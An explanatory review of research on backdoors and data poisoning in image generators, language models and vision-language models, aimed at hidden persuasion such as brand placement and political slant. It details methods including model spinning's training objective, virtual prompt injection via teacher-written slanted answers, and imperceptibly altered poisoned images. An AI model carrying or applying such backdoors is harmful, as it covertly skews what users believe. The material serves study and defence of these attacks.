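# Backdoor attacks on image and text generators and their use for hidden persuasion

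## What a backdoor in a generative model is

A backdoor in a generative model is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or topic. *BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an invented business deal. A fast-food corporation, X-Co, promises the technology company Y-Tech more advertising revenue if Y-Tech works X-Co's brand into its new image generator. After that, when a prompt contains the word "burger", the picture will very probably carry X-Co's branding. Y-Tech keeps the details subtle to avoid a backlash. The picture still shows a burger, and prompts for other things, such as a bicycle, produce ordinary pictures.

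In this example, "burger" is the trigger and the branding is the target behaviour, the output that the attacker wants the trigger to produce. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes two goals for the attacker. The model must keep performing well on clean inputs, so that people adopt it and suspect nothing. It must also produce the target behaviour reliably when the trigger is present, and only then.

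Researchers first studied backdoors in classifiers, models that sort inputs into fixed categories. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces the subject from BadNets, an early attack on image classifiers, to generative models, where attackers have planted backdoors that produce insecure code or a steered tone. In a classifier, a backdoor can only force a wrong label. For example, a small square of white pixels makes the model return whatever category the attacker chose. Attackers can change a generator's output in more ways, and *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts the target behaviours in image generators into five types: a predetermined picture, a patch laid over the image, an added object, a replaced object and a changed style.

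A user would notice a fixed picture or a swapped object at once. A slant, which is a bias in tone or content, is harder to notice because the model still answers the request. *Spinning Language Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2021) points out that a slant needs a task with more than one acceptable answer. For example, a news article has many fair summaries, and a backdoor can favour the ones that flatter a chosen name. Tagging the parts of speech in a sentence has one right answer, so any planted change would be an error.

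### How the two kinds of model work

Most of the image generators in this literature are diffusion models with three parts that matter for backdoors. The tokenizer splits the prompt into words or pieces of words and looks up a number for each in a fixed vocabulary. The text encoder, a neural network, turns those numbers into vectors that represent the prompt's meaning. The denoiser, another neural network, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the vectors, until an image remains.

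Training runs the other way, from image to noise. In the account that Gu (2024), in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*, gives, the developer takes a picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The factor a_t shrinks as the step number t grows, so almost nothing of the picture is left at the last step. The denoiser takes the noisy picture, the step number and the encoded caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise over many pictures and steps. Full-size images require a lot of computation, so many systems work on a compressed version and expand the result at the end.

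No caption describes everything in its picture. If a prompt does not mention the colour of a president's tie, the model still has to produce some colour, and it draws on training pictures with similar captions. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that targets these "unspecified features", where a planted detail contradicts nothing the user asked for.

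A language model comes about in stages. In pretraining, the developer collects a very large body of text, cuts it into tokens and trains the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions,

P(x₁, …, x_N) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁),

and training raises it for the texts in the collection. The resulting model can continue a text but does not dependably follow a request. Instruction tuning deals with that. It repeats the prediction exercise on a smaller set of requests paired with good responses. Many developers then have people rank the model's responses, and train it further towards the ones they preferred.

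Pretraining uses far more data than instruction tuning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, planted backdoors in Alpaca, a research model that learned to follow instructions from 52,000 examples. One would expect a few hundred poisoned examples to have much more effect among those 52,000 than in the pretraining text.

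### Triggers, and who types them

Yan and colleagues give a definition that covers most triggers. The attacker chooses a set of inputs and a hidden instruction. When a user's input is in the set, the model responds as if the instruction were attached to it. Otherwise, it responds to the input alone. In their main example, the set contains every request that involves discussing Joe Biden, and the hidden instruction asks for a negative description. The user never sees this instruction, and it isn't in the text the model receives.

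Attackers differ in which inputs they choose as triggers, and this choice largely determines who can set off the backdoor. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes backdoors that the attacker triggers from those that the user triggers. An attacker who will type the input can pick a rare token, a meaningless string that nobody else would enter. Such a trigger suits someone who wants to embarrass the model's provider or make an automated agent run a malicious script. In its glossary, the US standards agency NIST (2025) even states that the trigger "must be rare in the normal operating environment".

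A backdoor meant to persuade needs a trigger that users will type unprompted. A rare trigger is useless because the attacker isn't there to enter it. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) therefore ties "burger", "coffee" and "drink" to McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola, because people use such words in image prompts. However, common triggers are easier to detect, since anyone who generates a handful of burger pictures may notice the pattern.

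A composite trigger activates the backdoor only when two or more words occur together. *Lethe* (2025) notes that this sharply reduces accidental activation. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) spreads the words over different parts of the input, such as the instruction and the text it refers to. Naseh and colleagues pair an ordinary noun with an ordinary verb or adjective, such as "president" with "writing". Ordinary users still set off this kind of trigger, but less often than a one-word trigger. Composite triggers are also harder to find, because a tester with a list of 1,000 common words would have 499,500 pairs to check.

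A semantic trigger depends on what the input is about rather than on an exact string. In Yan and colleagues' Joe Biden example, the user again activates the trigger, here by raising the topic. Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Lethe* classifies topic triggers as "triggerless" attacks, while Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call a backdoor "semantic" whenever the attacker doesn't need to control the input, which would also include "burger".

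### What else can look like a backdoor

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the poisoner wants. A backdoor is only one possible result. Poisoning can also be untargeted and make a model worse for everybody, which NIST classes as an attack on availability. The distinction between backdoors and targeted poisoning is less clear. NIST uses "backdoor poisoning" only for attacks that insert a pattern into the input, and "targeted poisoning" for attacks that change the model's behaviour on particular inputs. Yan and colleagues concede in a footnote that their attack is, strictly speaking, targeted poisoning, but they call it a backdoor because it has a trigger.

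Ordinary bias is the hardest thing to tell from a backdoor. Models pick up associations from their data without any attacker, and some of these are strong. Naseh and colleagues asked an unmodified Stable Diffusion model for pictures of Chinese people eating, and 43.9% of the results showed an old person. Yan and colleagues found that the unmodified Alpaca model responded negatively to 10% of their requests about abortion and 6% of those about OpenAI. A single image of a branded burger or a single negative paragraph about a company is therefore not evidence of a backdoor. The usual test is to compare the suspect model with a clean copy, which researchers have because they planted the backdoor themselves. Outsiders often have no clean copy and must argue from how selective the bias is and how it got there.

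Hidden instructions in a prompt can produce the same output as a backdoor. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places an instruction in a web page or document that the model will read while answering. A company can also put an instruction in the text it silently adds to each user's request. Neither method changes the model's weights, and deleting the instruction removes the slant. Yan and colleagues suggest that a dishonest developer might prefer a backdoor because users sometimes coax a model into revealing its hidden instructions, and a reviewer can find them in the logs.

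Advertising may use much the same technique as these backdoors, but it is disclosed. If Y-Tech told its users that X-Co had paid for the burgers to appear, the deal would be product placement. Vice and colleagues observe that Google had already shown advertisements inside its search engine's generated results. They regard commercial revenue as normal but ask the provider to be transparent.

### Who can plant one

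| Attacker | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| The model's builder | All the training data, the training process, the weights and the running service | What users type |
| Someone who republishes a modified model | The weights in the uploaded copy, the data for the modification, any software packed with it | The original training, and what people do with the copy after downloading it |
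| Someone who only contributes data | A small number of training examples | The other data, the training process, the weights and the running service |

An attacker who builds the model, as Y-Tech does, has the easiest job technically. A republisher relies on people downloading ready-made models because training one from scratch is so expensive. Vice and colleagues consider two versions of this attacker. One alters the network's weights, while the other leaves them alone and hides a rule in the surrounding software. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that a slant in one model can carry over to models that others build from it.

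The data contributor looks like the weakest attacker. They might release a dataset and promote it, work for an annotation service, or put material on the web for a crawler to collect. NIST describes another route, in which an attacker targets a dataset that is only a list of web addresses, buys expired domains on the list, and changes the content they serve. An employee who slips examples into the company's data has the same kind of control but is better placed to use it.

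Souly and colleagues tested how much poisoned data an attacker has to contribute. Earlier work had assumed a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impossible quantity of text. They pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put the same number of poisoned documents into each. At every size, 250 documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. When the team poisoned instruction tuning instead, the absolute number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. At least for these backdoors, then, a large amount of clean data did not dilute the effect of a few poisoned examples. The backdoors were crude, however. In the pretraining runs, the trigger made the model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but not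 persuasive. In a further experiment, the trigger switched the output from English to German, which is a little closer to slanting the text because the output stays coherent.

People looking for the backdoor don't know the trigger in advance, and they also differ in how much access they have to the model. Someone who downloads a republished model has white-box access, meaning they have its weights and internal activity. A user of Y-Tech's website has black-box access, meaning they have only the model's inputs and outputs, though the site may provide a little more, such as the probability of each word in the answer.

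### How researchers measure one

The studies repeatedly use three measures. The attack success rate is the share of triggered outputs that contain what the attacker wanted, as judged by a stated test. The bias rate is the share of all generated images that show a given feature, and researchers measure it in both clean and backdoored models. Utility is how well the model still performs its ordinary task. Researchers usually score image generators on how closely the picture matches the prompt, and language models on a benchmark or a graded set of answers.

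In an invented example, a tester generates one image for each of 1,000 prompts, 200 of which mention a burger. The clean model puts the brand in 20 of the 200 burger pictures and in none of the other 800. The backdoored model puts it in 160 of the 200 and in 8 of the 800. The attack success rate is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The bias rate rises from 2% to 16.8% over all 1,000 images, but from 10% to 80% over the burger prompts alone. A bias rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompts it covers. The success rate somewhat overstates the backdoor's effect, since the clean model already puts the brand in 10% of burger pictures. If the pictures for the other 800 prompts match their prompts equally well on average in both models, utility is intact.

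Those 8 stray pictures also matter because a backdoor that activates without its trigger is easier to find. Souly and colleagues test for this with near-triggers, which are strings that resemble the real trigger. Yan and colleagues, whose trigger is a topic, test with requests of the same type about a different subject.

The words "as judged by a stated test" matter because different tests can give different results. In one of Vice and colleagues' experiments, an image classifier found the brand in 88% of the pictures, while a captioning tool named it in only 39%. Tests can also agree closely. When Naseh and colleagues had people check 500 images for a planted racial feature, the human rate was 89.0% and the automatic rate was 87.4%.

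Not every attacker wants a high success rate. Naseh and colleagues expect users to become suspicious as the bias rate nears 100%, so their hypothetical attacker aims only for a clear increase over the clean model's rate. For hidden persuasion, the difference between the clean and backdoored models' bias rates is therefore more informative than the success rate alone.

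## Language models that slant their answers on a chosen name or topic

### Accurate and slanted at once

Unlike a backdoored classifier, which can only give a wrong label, a backdoored summariser can present a chosen name favourably and stay accurate, because an article has many fair summaries. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this attack "model spinning", after the "spin" that press officers put on political news.

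Earlier backdoors in text generators inserted a fixed phrase or mistranslation, whatever the input was about. That makes for poor propaganda, because the same compliment at the end of every summary soon looks odd. A spun model has to write a different sentence for each article, one that suits both the article and the attacker. The attacker therefore can't write the target output in advance and can only choose a test that it should pass, such as a positive rating from a sentiment classifier. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call passing this test the meta-task. They tried meta-tasks for sentiment, toxicity and entailment, which means that the output supports a given idea, such as "success".

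One example uses a BBC article about the old shale-mine heaps near the Scottish town of Livingston. The clean model wrote that the town is home to some of the last remaining miners' communities. When the article contained the trigger, a model spun for positive sentiment wrote of "a strong sense of optimism about the future" in the area, and one spun for negative sentiment wrote that local people were disappointed by a lack of progress in the mining sector. Someone who had not read the article would have little reason to doubt any of the three versions.

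### How to train for a slant

The obvious way to slant a model's summaries toward a chosen name is to train it on articles that mention the name, paired with flattering summaries. For a new product or a little-known politician, no such pairs exist, so somebody would have to write the summaries by hand. In 2021 an attacker couldn't easily generate them either, because a model that writes flattering summaries on demand was what the attacker was trying to build.

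Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead changed the training process. They used an existing sentiment classifier to score the summariser's output during training, so that the summariser would learn to produce high-scoring text whenever the trigger was present. The two models can't be connected directly, because the classifier takes words as input, while the summariser outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary at each position in the text. In normal use, software picks one word at each position from these probabilities. Training can't work through that step, because it relies on calculating how a small change in each of the summariser's weights would change the loss, a number that measures how bad the output is. A small change in the probabilities usually leaves the same word most likely, so the loss stays the same and the calculation doesn't show how to adjust the weights.

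Their solution leaves out the choice of a word. For each position, they take the vectors with which the classifier represents words and average them, weighting each vector by the summariser's probability for that word:

pseudo-word = p₁ · e₁ + p₂ · e₂ + … + p_V · e_V

Here p_i is the probability of word i, e_i is the classifier's vector for it, and V is the number of words in the vocabulary. The resulting point usually matches no real word, hence the name pseudo-word. Suppose that after "Residents" the summariser gives "discussed" 50%, "criticised" 30% and "welcomed" 20%. The pseudo-word lies between the three vectors, and the classifier can process it as if it were a word. If the probability of "welcomed" rises a little, the point moves a little and so does the classifier's score. Training can therefore work out how changes to the summariser's weights would affect the score. The classifier's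 weights stay frozen, so the score can improve only if the summariser's output changes.

The average makes sense only if both models use the same vocabulary. The summarisation model and the classifier did, but the German-English translation model shared only about 23,000 of its 58,000 tokens with the classifier, and converting between the two vocabularies lost some of the content.

The training needs examples with and without the trigger. For each article x with reference summary y, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made a copy x* in which the trigger replaces some name, and they swapped the name in the summary as well, which gives ỹ. The full objective is

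ℓ = α · L_main(x, y) + (1 − α) · L_spin(x*, z) + (1/c) · [α · L_main(x*, ỹ) + (1 − α) · L_spin(x, z̄)]

L_main measures how far the output is from the reference summary. L_spin measures how far the classifier's verdict is from a chosen label, which is either the sentiment that the attacker wants (z) or its opposite (z̄). The terms do the following:

- L_main(x, y) keeps the model good at summarising ordinary articles.
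- L_spin(x*, z) pushes the output towards the wanted sentiment when the trigger is present.
- L_main(x*, ỹ) keeps the model summarising properly when the trigger is present.
- L_spin(x, z̄) pushes the output away from the wanted sentiment when the trigger is absent, so that the slant doesn't spread to everything.

The weight α sets the balance between accuracy and slant, and the constant c scales down the two terms in square brackets. The attack fails without those two terms. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed both, the classifier rated over 99% of the triggered outputs positive, but the outputs' ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, fell from about 42 to below 2. The model was producing text that the classifier scored as positive but that no longer summarised the input.

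### What model spinning achieved

The experiments used small models. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, continued news texts, a 140-million-parameter version of BART wrote summaries, and two models of about 75 million parameters each produced translations. The trigger was usually the word "Bolshevik". The table gives the share of outputs with the sentiment the attacker chose. In the last column, higher is better for ROUGE-1 and BLEU, a similar score for translations. Lower is better for perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word.

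| Task | Clean model | Spun model, no trigger | Spun model, trigger | Quality, clean model → spun model with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising BBC news | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% | ROUGE-1 41.7 → 40.2 |
| Summarising CNN and Daily Mail news | 42.7% | 40.2% | 54.3% | ROUGE-1 42.2 → 40.8 |
| Summarising news from 38 publishers | 48.9% | 48.4% | 51.3% | ROUGE-1 38.6 → 35.0 |
| Summarising chat dialogues | 52.3% | 50.7% | 75.8% | ROUGE-1 48.0 → 46.5 |
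| Summarising patents | 83.6% | 44.3% | 91.7% | ROUGE-1 40.1 → 39.9 |
| Continuing a news text | 48.3% | 34.8% | 94.4% | Perplexity 26.3 → 29.4 |
| Translating German to English | 31.2% | 31.5% | 53.6% | BLEU 39.4 → 32.1 |
| Translating Russian to English | 34.5% | 34.5% | 48.1% | BLEU 29.7 → 25.2 |

On the BBC articles, the spun model's share of positive summaries rose by 24 percentage points, while its ROUGE score fell by 1.5 points. On the collection from 38 publishers, the slant was barely measurable and quality fell more. Translation lost the most quality, probably because the texts were short, so changing a single word could alter a sentence's meaning. The attack also worked with the other meta-tasks. On the BBC articles, the share of summaries that the classifier linked to "success" rose from 14.6% to 43.4%, and the share that it rated toxic rose from 31.3% to 48.9%.

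In the patent results, the spun model was 47 points more positive with the trigger than without it, but only 8 points more positive than the clean model. The first gap is larger because the spun model was far less positive than the clean one when the trigger was absent. The last term of the objective had presumably pushed it that way.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The sentiment classifier that graded the outputs was also used to train the model, so some of the gain may reflect the classifier's quirks and not anything a reader would notice. The printed samples support this suspicion. One generated passage about a Scottish region uses "fantastic" four times, and a summary from the positively spun model begins "A badass lion has escaped". ROUGE is also limited because it measures shared words, not truth. The optimistic summary of the Livingston article scored 37.3,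 compared with 32.1 for the clean model's summary.

The effect varied with the trigger, but not in any obvious way. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried common and rare names from the news, along with invented ones such as "Marsha Mellow". The increase in the share of positive summaries ranged from 8.4 points for "David Attenborough" to 29.5 for "Mozilla". Common single words such as "Twitter" raised the share by about 28 points and common pairs such as "Prime Minister" by only about 10, but rare names fell at both ends of the range. Invented names raised it by 22 to 28 points, so an attacker can use a name before it is well known. The paper's detection test can expose a spun model if the tester's list of suspected triggers includes the right name.

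Many summaries stayed negative even with the trigger present. Where the trigger appeared in the article affected the result, and an attacker who doesn't write the articles can't control that. Some news is also so bad that no coherent summary of it could be positive.

An attacker could run a spun model directly, for example behind an account that posts automatic news summaries, or try to get the slant into models that other people build. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested three ways to do the latter, all with positive sentiment on the BBC articles, where the clean model's rate was 41.2%. In the first, they added about 80,000 slanted summaries written by the spun model to the 204,000 examples in the training set. A clean model trained on the mixture reached 53.7%. In the second, the victim downloaded a spun general-purpose model and trained it to summarise, which gave 47.6%. In the third, the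 victim took a spun summariser and trained it further on clean data, which gave 44.8%. Some of the slant carried over each time, but at most about half, and that took a training set in which more than a quarter of the examples were poisoned.

### A hidden instruction learned from examples

By 2023, slanted examples were no longer scarce, because chat models could write a biased answer to almost any request when told to. Yan and colleagues used such answers to plant hidden instructions in a model, an attack they call virtual prompt injection. The attacker only has to contribute training data, whereas model spinning requires control over the training process.

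The researchers had one OpenAI model write requests about the topic and another answer them under an instruction to lean subtly in one direction. They then deleted the instruction and kept the requests and answers. The resulting training data pairs ordinary questions about the topic with answers that all lean the same way. To predict those answers well, a model trained on them has to behave as if the instruction were still there. Searching the training data for the instruction's wording would find nothing.

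The main experiments poisoned the dataset of 52,000 examples used to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca. With 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the data, the share of negative answers to requests about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. With half as many, it rose to 26%. The effect levelled off at about 520 examples, the number used for the results below. Each figure is the share of negative answers to 200 test requests, as judged by ChatGPT. The "teacher" is the OpenAI model that wrote the poisoned answers.

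| Topic | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca with the instruction in the prompt | Poisoned Alpaca, no instruction | Teacher with the instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% | 44% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% | 34% |

On all three topics, the poisoned model followed the instruction without being given it more often than the clean model did when given it explicitly. Alpaca was not very good at following instructions, but it was trained on poisoned examples of how a more capable model would respond, and it came close to matching that model's rate. The rate stayed below 100% partly because some test requests ask for a plain fact, such as which president Biden served under, or for his achievements, and a negative reply would hardly answer them.

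Yan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was the easiest target because the pretraining data contained little about such a young company, whereas people have argued about abortion for decades. This may be right, but a simpler explanation is that Alpaca may have inherited the difference from its teacher. The teacher was never poisoned, yet its rates, in the last column of the table, follow the same order, and it was already less likely to give negative answers about abortion.

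The attack mainly lowered the quality of answers on the chosen topic. GPT-4 gave answers to general requests an average grade of 5.0 out of 10, against 5.1 for the clean model, and answers about comparable topics changed little. Grades fell from 7.3 to 5.3 for answers about Biden and from 7.0 to 4.4 for answers about OpenAI. The teacher's grades fell about as much when it followed the instruction openly, so the slant seems to be responsible rather than the poisoning. An automatic grader can evidently detect a problem with these answers. Yan and colleagues read some of them and thought that people would struggle to spot the bias without looking things up, but they didn't test this on readers.

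There was less room to increase positive answers about Biden and OpenAI. The clean model was already positive in 82.5% of its answers about Biden and 82% about OpenAI, and poisoning raised these rates to 93% and 97%. The gain was large only on abortion, where the rate rose from 35.5% to 73%. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) reported in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* that they had difficulty producing positive bias with their backdoors, which again raised the question of whether praise is harder to plant in general.

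Yan and colleagues found it easier to train Alpaca to slant its answers than to add something unrelated to the request. When they trained it to insert a pointless line of code whenever someone asked for a Python program, it needed about ten times as many examples before the training had any effect. With 520 examples, the line appeared in 39.6% of the answers, against 95.7% for the teacher model. A slanted opinion about Biden still answers a question about Biden, but they suspect that the model treats an unrelated insertion as noise.

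The negative slant was about as strong in a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca as in the smaller version. When the team poisoned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service, 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

### Recommending a brand

A company that pays for hidden influence may care more about being named than about tone. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent prepare the poisoned examples, then measured how often models recommended McDonald's when a request contained "fast food". They mixed 10 to 200 poisoned examples with clean ones, using 1,000 clean examples in the runs on open models. The table gives the attack success rates, with a dash where they reported no result.

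| Model | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 66.1% | 89.0% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.3% | 74.1% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8% | 62.8% | 82.5% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.1% | – | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | 99.9% |

The agent itself contributed little to these rates. With 200 poisoned examples, older attacks with hand-made triggers, including virtual prompt injection, reached 88.6% to 100% on the three open models. Nearly any consistent set of examples seems to be enough, at least when the poisoned share is this large. Here it was one in six (200 of 1,200), whereas Yan and colleagues poisoned one in a thousand.

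The main results also lack a figure for an unpoisoned model. This matters more here than in most experiments because a clean model asked about fast food will presumably name McDonald's fairly often. Ordinary behaviour may therefore account for part of the lower rates, which run from 30.8% to 60.7%, but it is harder to explain the rates above 90% that way.

The GPT-4o results show that a strong commercial model can learn the behaviour as easily as a small open one. Li and colleagues uploaded the poisoned data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains a separate copy for the customer, so the results do not show that an outsider could plant the behaviour in the version that everybody uses. The realistic attacker is a business that builds its own chatbot on such a copy and offers it to people who assume it is neutral. The same paper reports a 98.7% success rate for planted political bias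 with 200 examples.

### False accounts of pictures

Vision-language models are chat models that accept a picture along with a question, and people use them to find out what they are looking at. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) poisoned such models so that they gave false but well-argued accounts of certain pictures. One task was to make the model describe junk food as healthy, and another was to make it present video games as good for children's physical health. The trigger is the content of the picture rather than any word in the user's question, so it is a semantic trigger in image form.

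A poisoned example looks harmless to a person who checks the data. It might be a photograph of a healthy meal with a caption that praises its vitamins. The attacker has altered the photograph imperceptibly so that the model's image encoder represents it much as it would a photograph of a burger with fries. During training, the model learns to connect that representation with the praise, so when a user later shows it a real burger, it praises the burger in similar terms.

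Xu and colleagues mixed the poisoned examples into a set of 3,500 clean ones. They report that about 50 poisoned examples were enough to alter the models' behaviour, and that scores on two standard benchmarks barely changed. With 50 examples, the attack succeeded more than half the time on every task in MiniGPT-v2, one of the two models they poisoned. A clean copy of the other model, LLaVA-1.5, already called video games good for physical health in about half of the test pictures, which made the baseline for that task unusual.

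The two tasks also produced different kinds of misleading answers. When asked whether a burger with fries was healthy, the poisoned LLaVA-1.5 answered yes and listed fresh tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. A user who can see the picture can tell that this is wrong. When asked about a girl playing a video game, the model replied that games can improve reflexes and hand-eye coordination. That answer contradicts nothing in the picture and is a fair but partial argument, although the clean model's answer included a warning about long periods of sitting. It is much closer to what Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mean by a slant, which is choosing one defensible answer over another.

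Eleven people rated the answers and were told to ignore whether they were factually correct. The poisoned models' answers remained coherent, and only the junk food answers became slightly less relevant to the pictures, as one would expect if they mention cucumbers that aren't there. Xu and colleagues call their method a "Persuasion Attack", but they measured the text's coherence and relevance and did not test whether anyone believed it.

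### Planting a preference in pretraining

The attacks on Alpaca, on the models that recommended McDonald's and on the vision-language models all took place in fine-tuning, where the data sets are small enough for a careful developer to read or at least filter. Pretraining data sets are too large for anyone to read. Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, even in a model with 13 billion parameters, which makes pretraining look like an attractive route for propaganda. But their backdoor made the models produce gibberish, which they chose because they could measure it in a pretrained model before any instruction tuning. Their fine-tuning experiments planted compliance with harmful requests, so neither set of experiments tested persuasion.

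Souly and colleagues give two reasons why that result may not extend to a slanted chatbot. A more complex behaviour may need more documents than gibberish does, and they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their limited evidence suggests some fading, since the backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text.

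*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) had already tested an attack closer to persuasion. The team pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The poisoned documents were imitation chats in which a user compares two things and the assistant always prefers the same one, for example HP printers over Epson. The team wrote 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones in which the assistant always picked the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues do not count this as a backdoor, because it has no trigger phrase and affects every user. It would qualify under Yan and colleagues' definition, because the bias appears only when someone raises the chosen comparison.

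Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on questions that the model had not seen in training, comparing the probability it gave to an answer favouring the target with the probability it gave to one favouring a rival. The poisoned models still leaned towards the planted answers about both products and facts after instruction tuning and training on people's preferences. One model's reply to a user stated that Texas is slightly smaller than California. However, the attack used a large amount of poisoned data. At 0.1% of the training data, it came to 100 million tokens, compared with about 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller amounts only for an attack that made models produce gibberish.

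Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) later tested smaller doses of brand preference in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They first asked whether text planted in public comment sections would reach a training set. In a sample of about 182,000 web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, 3.4% had comments. In a simulation, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that carried them then passed the filters for language and quality. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of all pages could bring a planted comment into the training data, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in a recent open data set. Text placed in online advertisements did not get through, because the crawler saves pages before the advertisements load. Graf and colleagues posted nothing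 on real websites and tested only one filtering system, so the rate for a commercial developer could be quite different.

They then pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with known amounts of poison. Each model learned to favour one side of a pair, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. A model without any preference would favour the planted side in about half of the test comparisons. The results for the largest model were as follows:

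| Poison as a share of the training tokens | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The smallest dose comes to roughly 520,000 tokens, about as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but spread over many more, shorter passages. It moved the pretrained model by 11 points. Training a model to prefer a brand can therefore take about as much text as training it to produce gibberish, at least at this model size. Most of the preference disappeared after instruction tuning on clean data, which left the model only 2 or 3 points above its clean counterpart at any dose. Some of that gap could be due to chance, since each pair of brands had 20 test comparisons.

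Larger models lost more of the planted preference during instruction tuning. At the highest dose of poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. In the largest model, poisoned passages with question-and-answer labels left an effect of about 2 points, but passages without those labels, which look more like ordinary web text, left none.

This is hard to reconcile with the persistence that Zhang and colleagues found in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different clean data in the later stages of training. Zhang and colleagues also added preference training, which should weaken the planted bias further. Neither paper explains the difference. So far, the evidence that a few examples can slant a finished chat model comes from fine-tuning, where Yan and colleagues needed only 52.

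## Where in an image generator a brand or bias can be planted

An image generator passes the prompt through several parts, and an attacker can tamper with any of them. If the prompt is "a cup of coffee on a table", a Starbucks logo on the cup would not contradict it, because the user hasn't said what the cup looks like. To put the logo there, the attacker can change the numbers that the tokenizer produces, the vectors that the text encoder makes from them, or the denoiser's response to those vectors.

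The backdoor's location affects how it can be removed. Developers often build generators around a text encoder that somebody else trained. Replacing that encoder with a clean one would remove a backdoor in the encoder, but not one in the denoiser.

### Early attacks on the text encoder and the denoiser

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, altered only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. Their trigger was usually a single character that a reader would overlook, such as the Cyrillic "о", which looks like a Latin "o" but has a different character code. In their opening example, a prompt for a boat on a lake produces pictures of the singer Rick Astley once it contains the Cyrillic letter. The coffee prompt would also produce pictures of Astley if someone replaced the "o" in "coffee" with the Cyrillic letter.

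Their method uses two copies of the encoder. The clean copy, E, stays fixed, and the other copy, Ẽ, learns from it by reducing this loss:

loss = average of d(E(w), Ẽ(w)) + β · average of d(E(y), Ẽ(v*))

Here w is an ordinary prompt, v* is a prompt containing the trigger, y is the text the attacker wants the generator to follow, and d measures how far apart two encodings are. The first term keeps the vectors for ordinary prompts where they were. The second moves the vectors for any triggered prompt to where the clean encoder puts the attacker's text. The constant β balances the two terms. The denoiser is unchanged, but when a prompt contains the trigger, it receives the vectors for the attacker's text instead. Training needs only text, and planting one backdoor took less than two minutes.

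Struppek and colleagues planted up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger character. Pictures for clean prompts kept their quality, and the encoder became only slightly worse at matching photographs to labels. They also moved an encoder with 32 backdoors, unchanged, into an image search system. When they repeated one query and varied only the trigger character, the system returned pictures close to the hidden targets. A backdoor in a shared component can therefore affect products that the attacker never tampered with.

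A second version of the attack keeps the user's prompt and changes one attribute, for example by making the picture black and white. Struppek and colleagues also used ordinary words as triggers, linking the word "male" to attributes the user had not asked for. This is much closer to planting a bias than the first version of the attack, but they showed it only in sample pictures and did not measure how often it worked. It sometimes failed on celebrities with a distinctive appearance.

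Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, argued that an attack on the text encoder gives limited control over the picture because it doesn't change the diffusion process. Their attack, BadT2I, changes the denoiser. An invisible character in the prompt then makes the model add a patch to the corner of the picture, swap one object for another or change the style.

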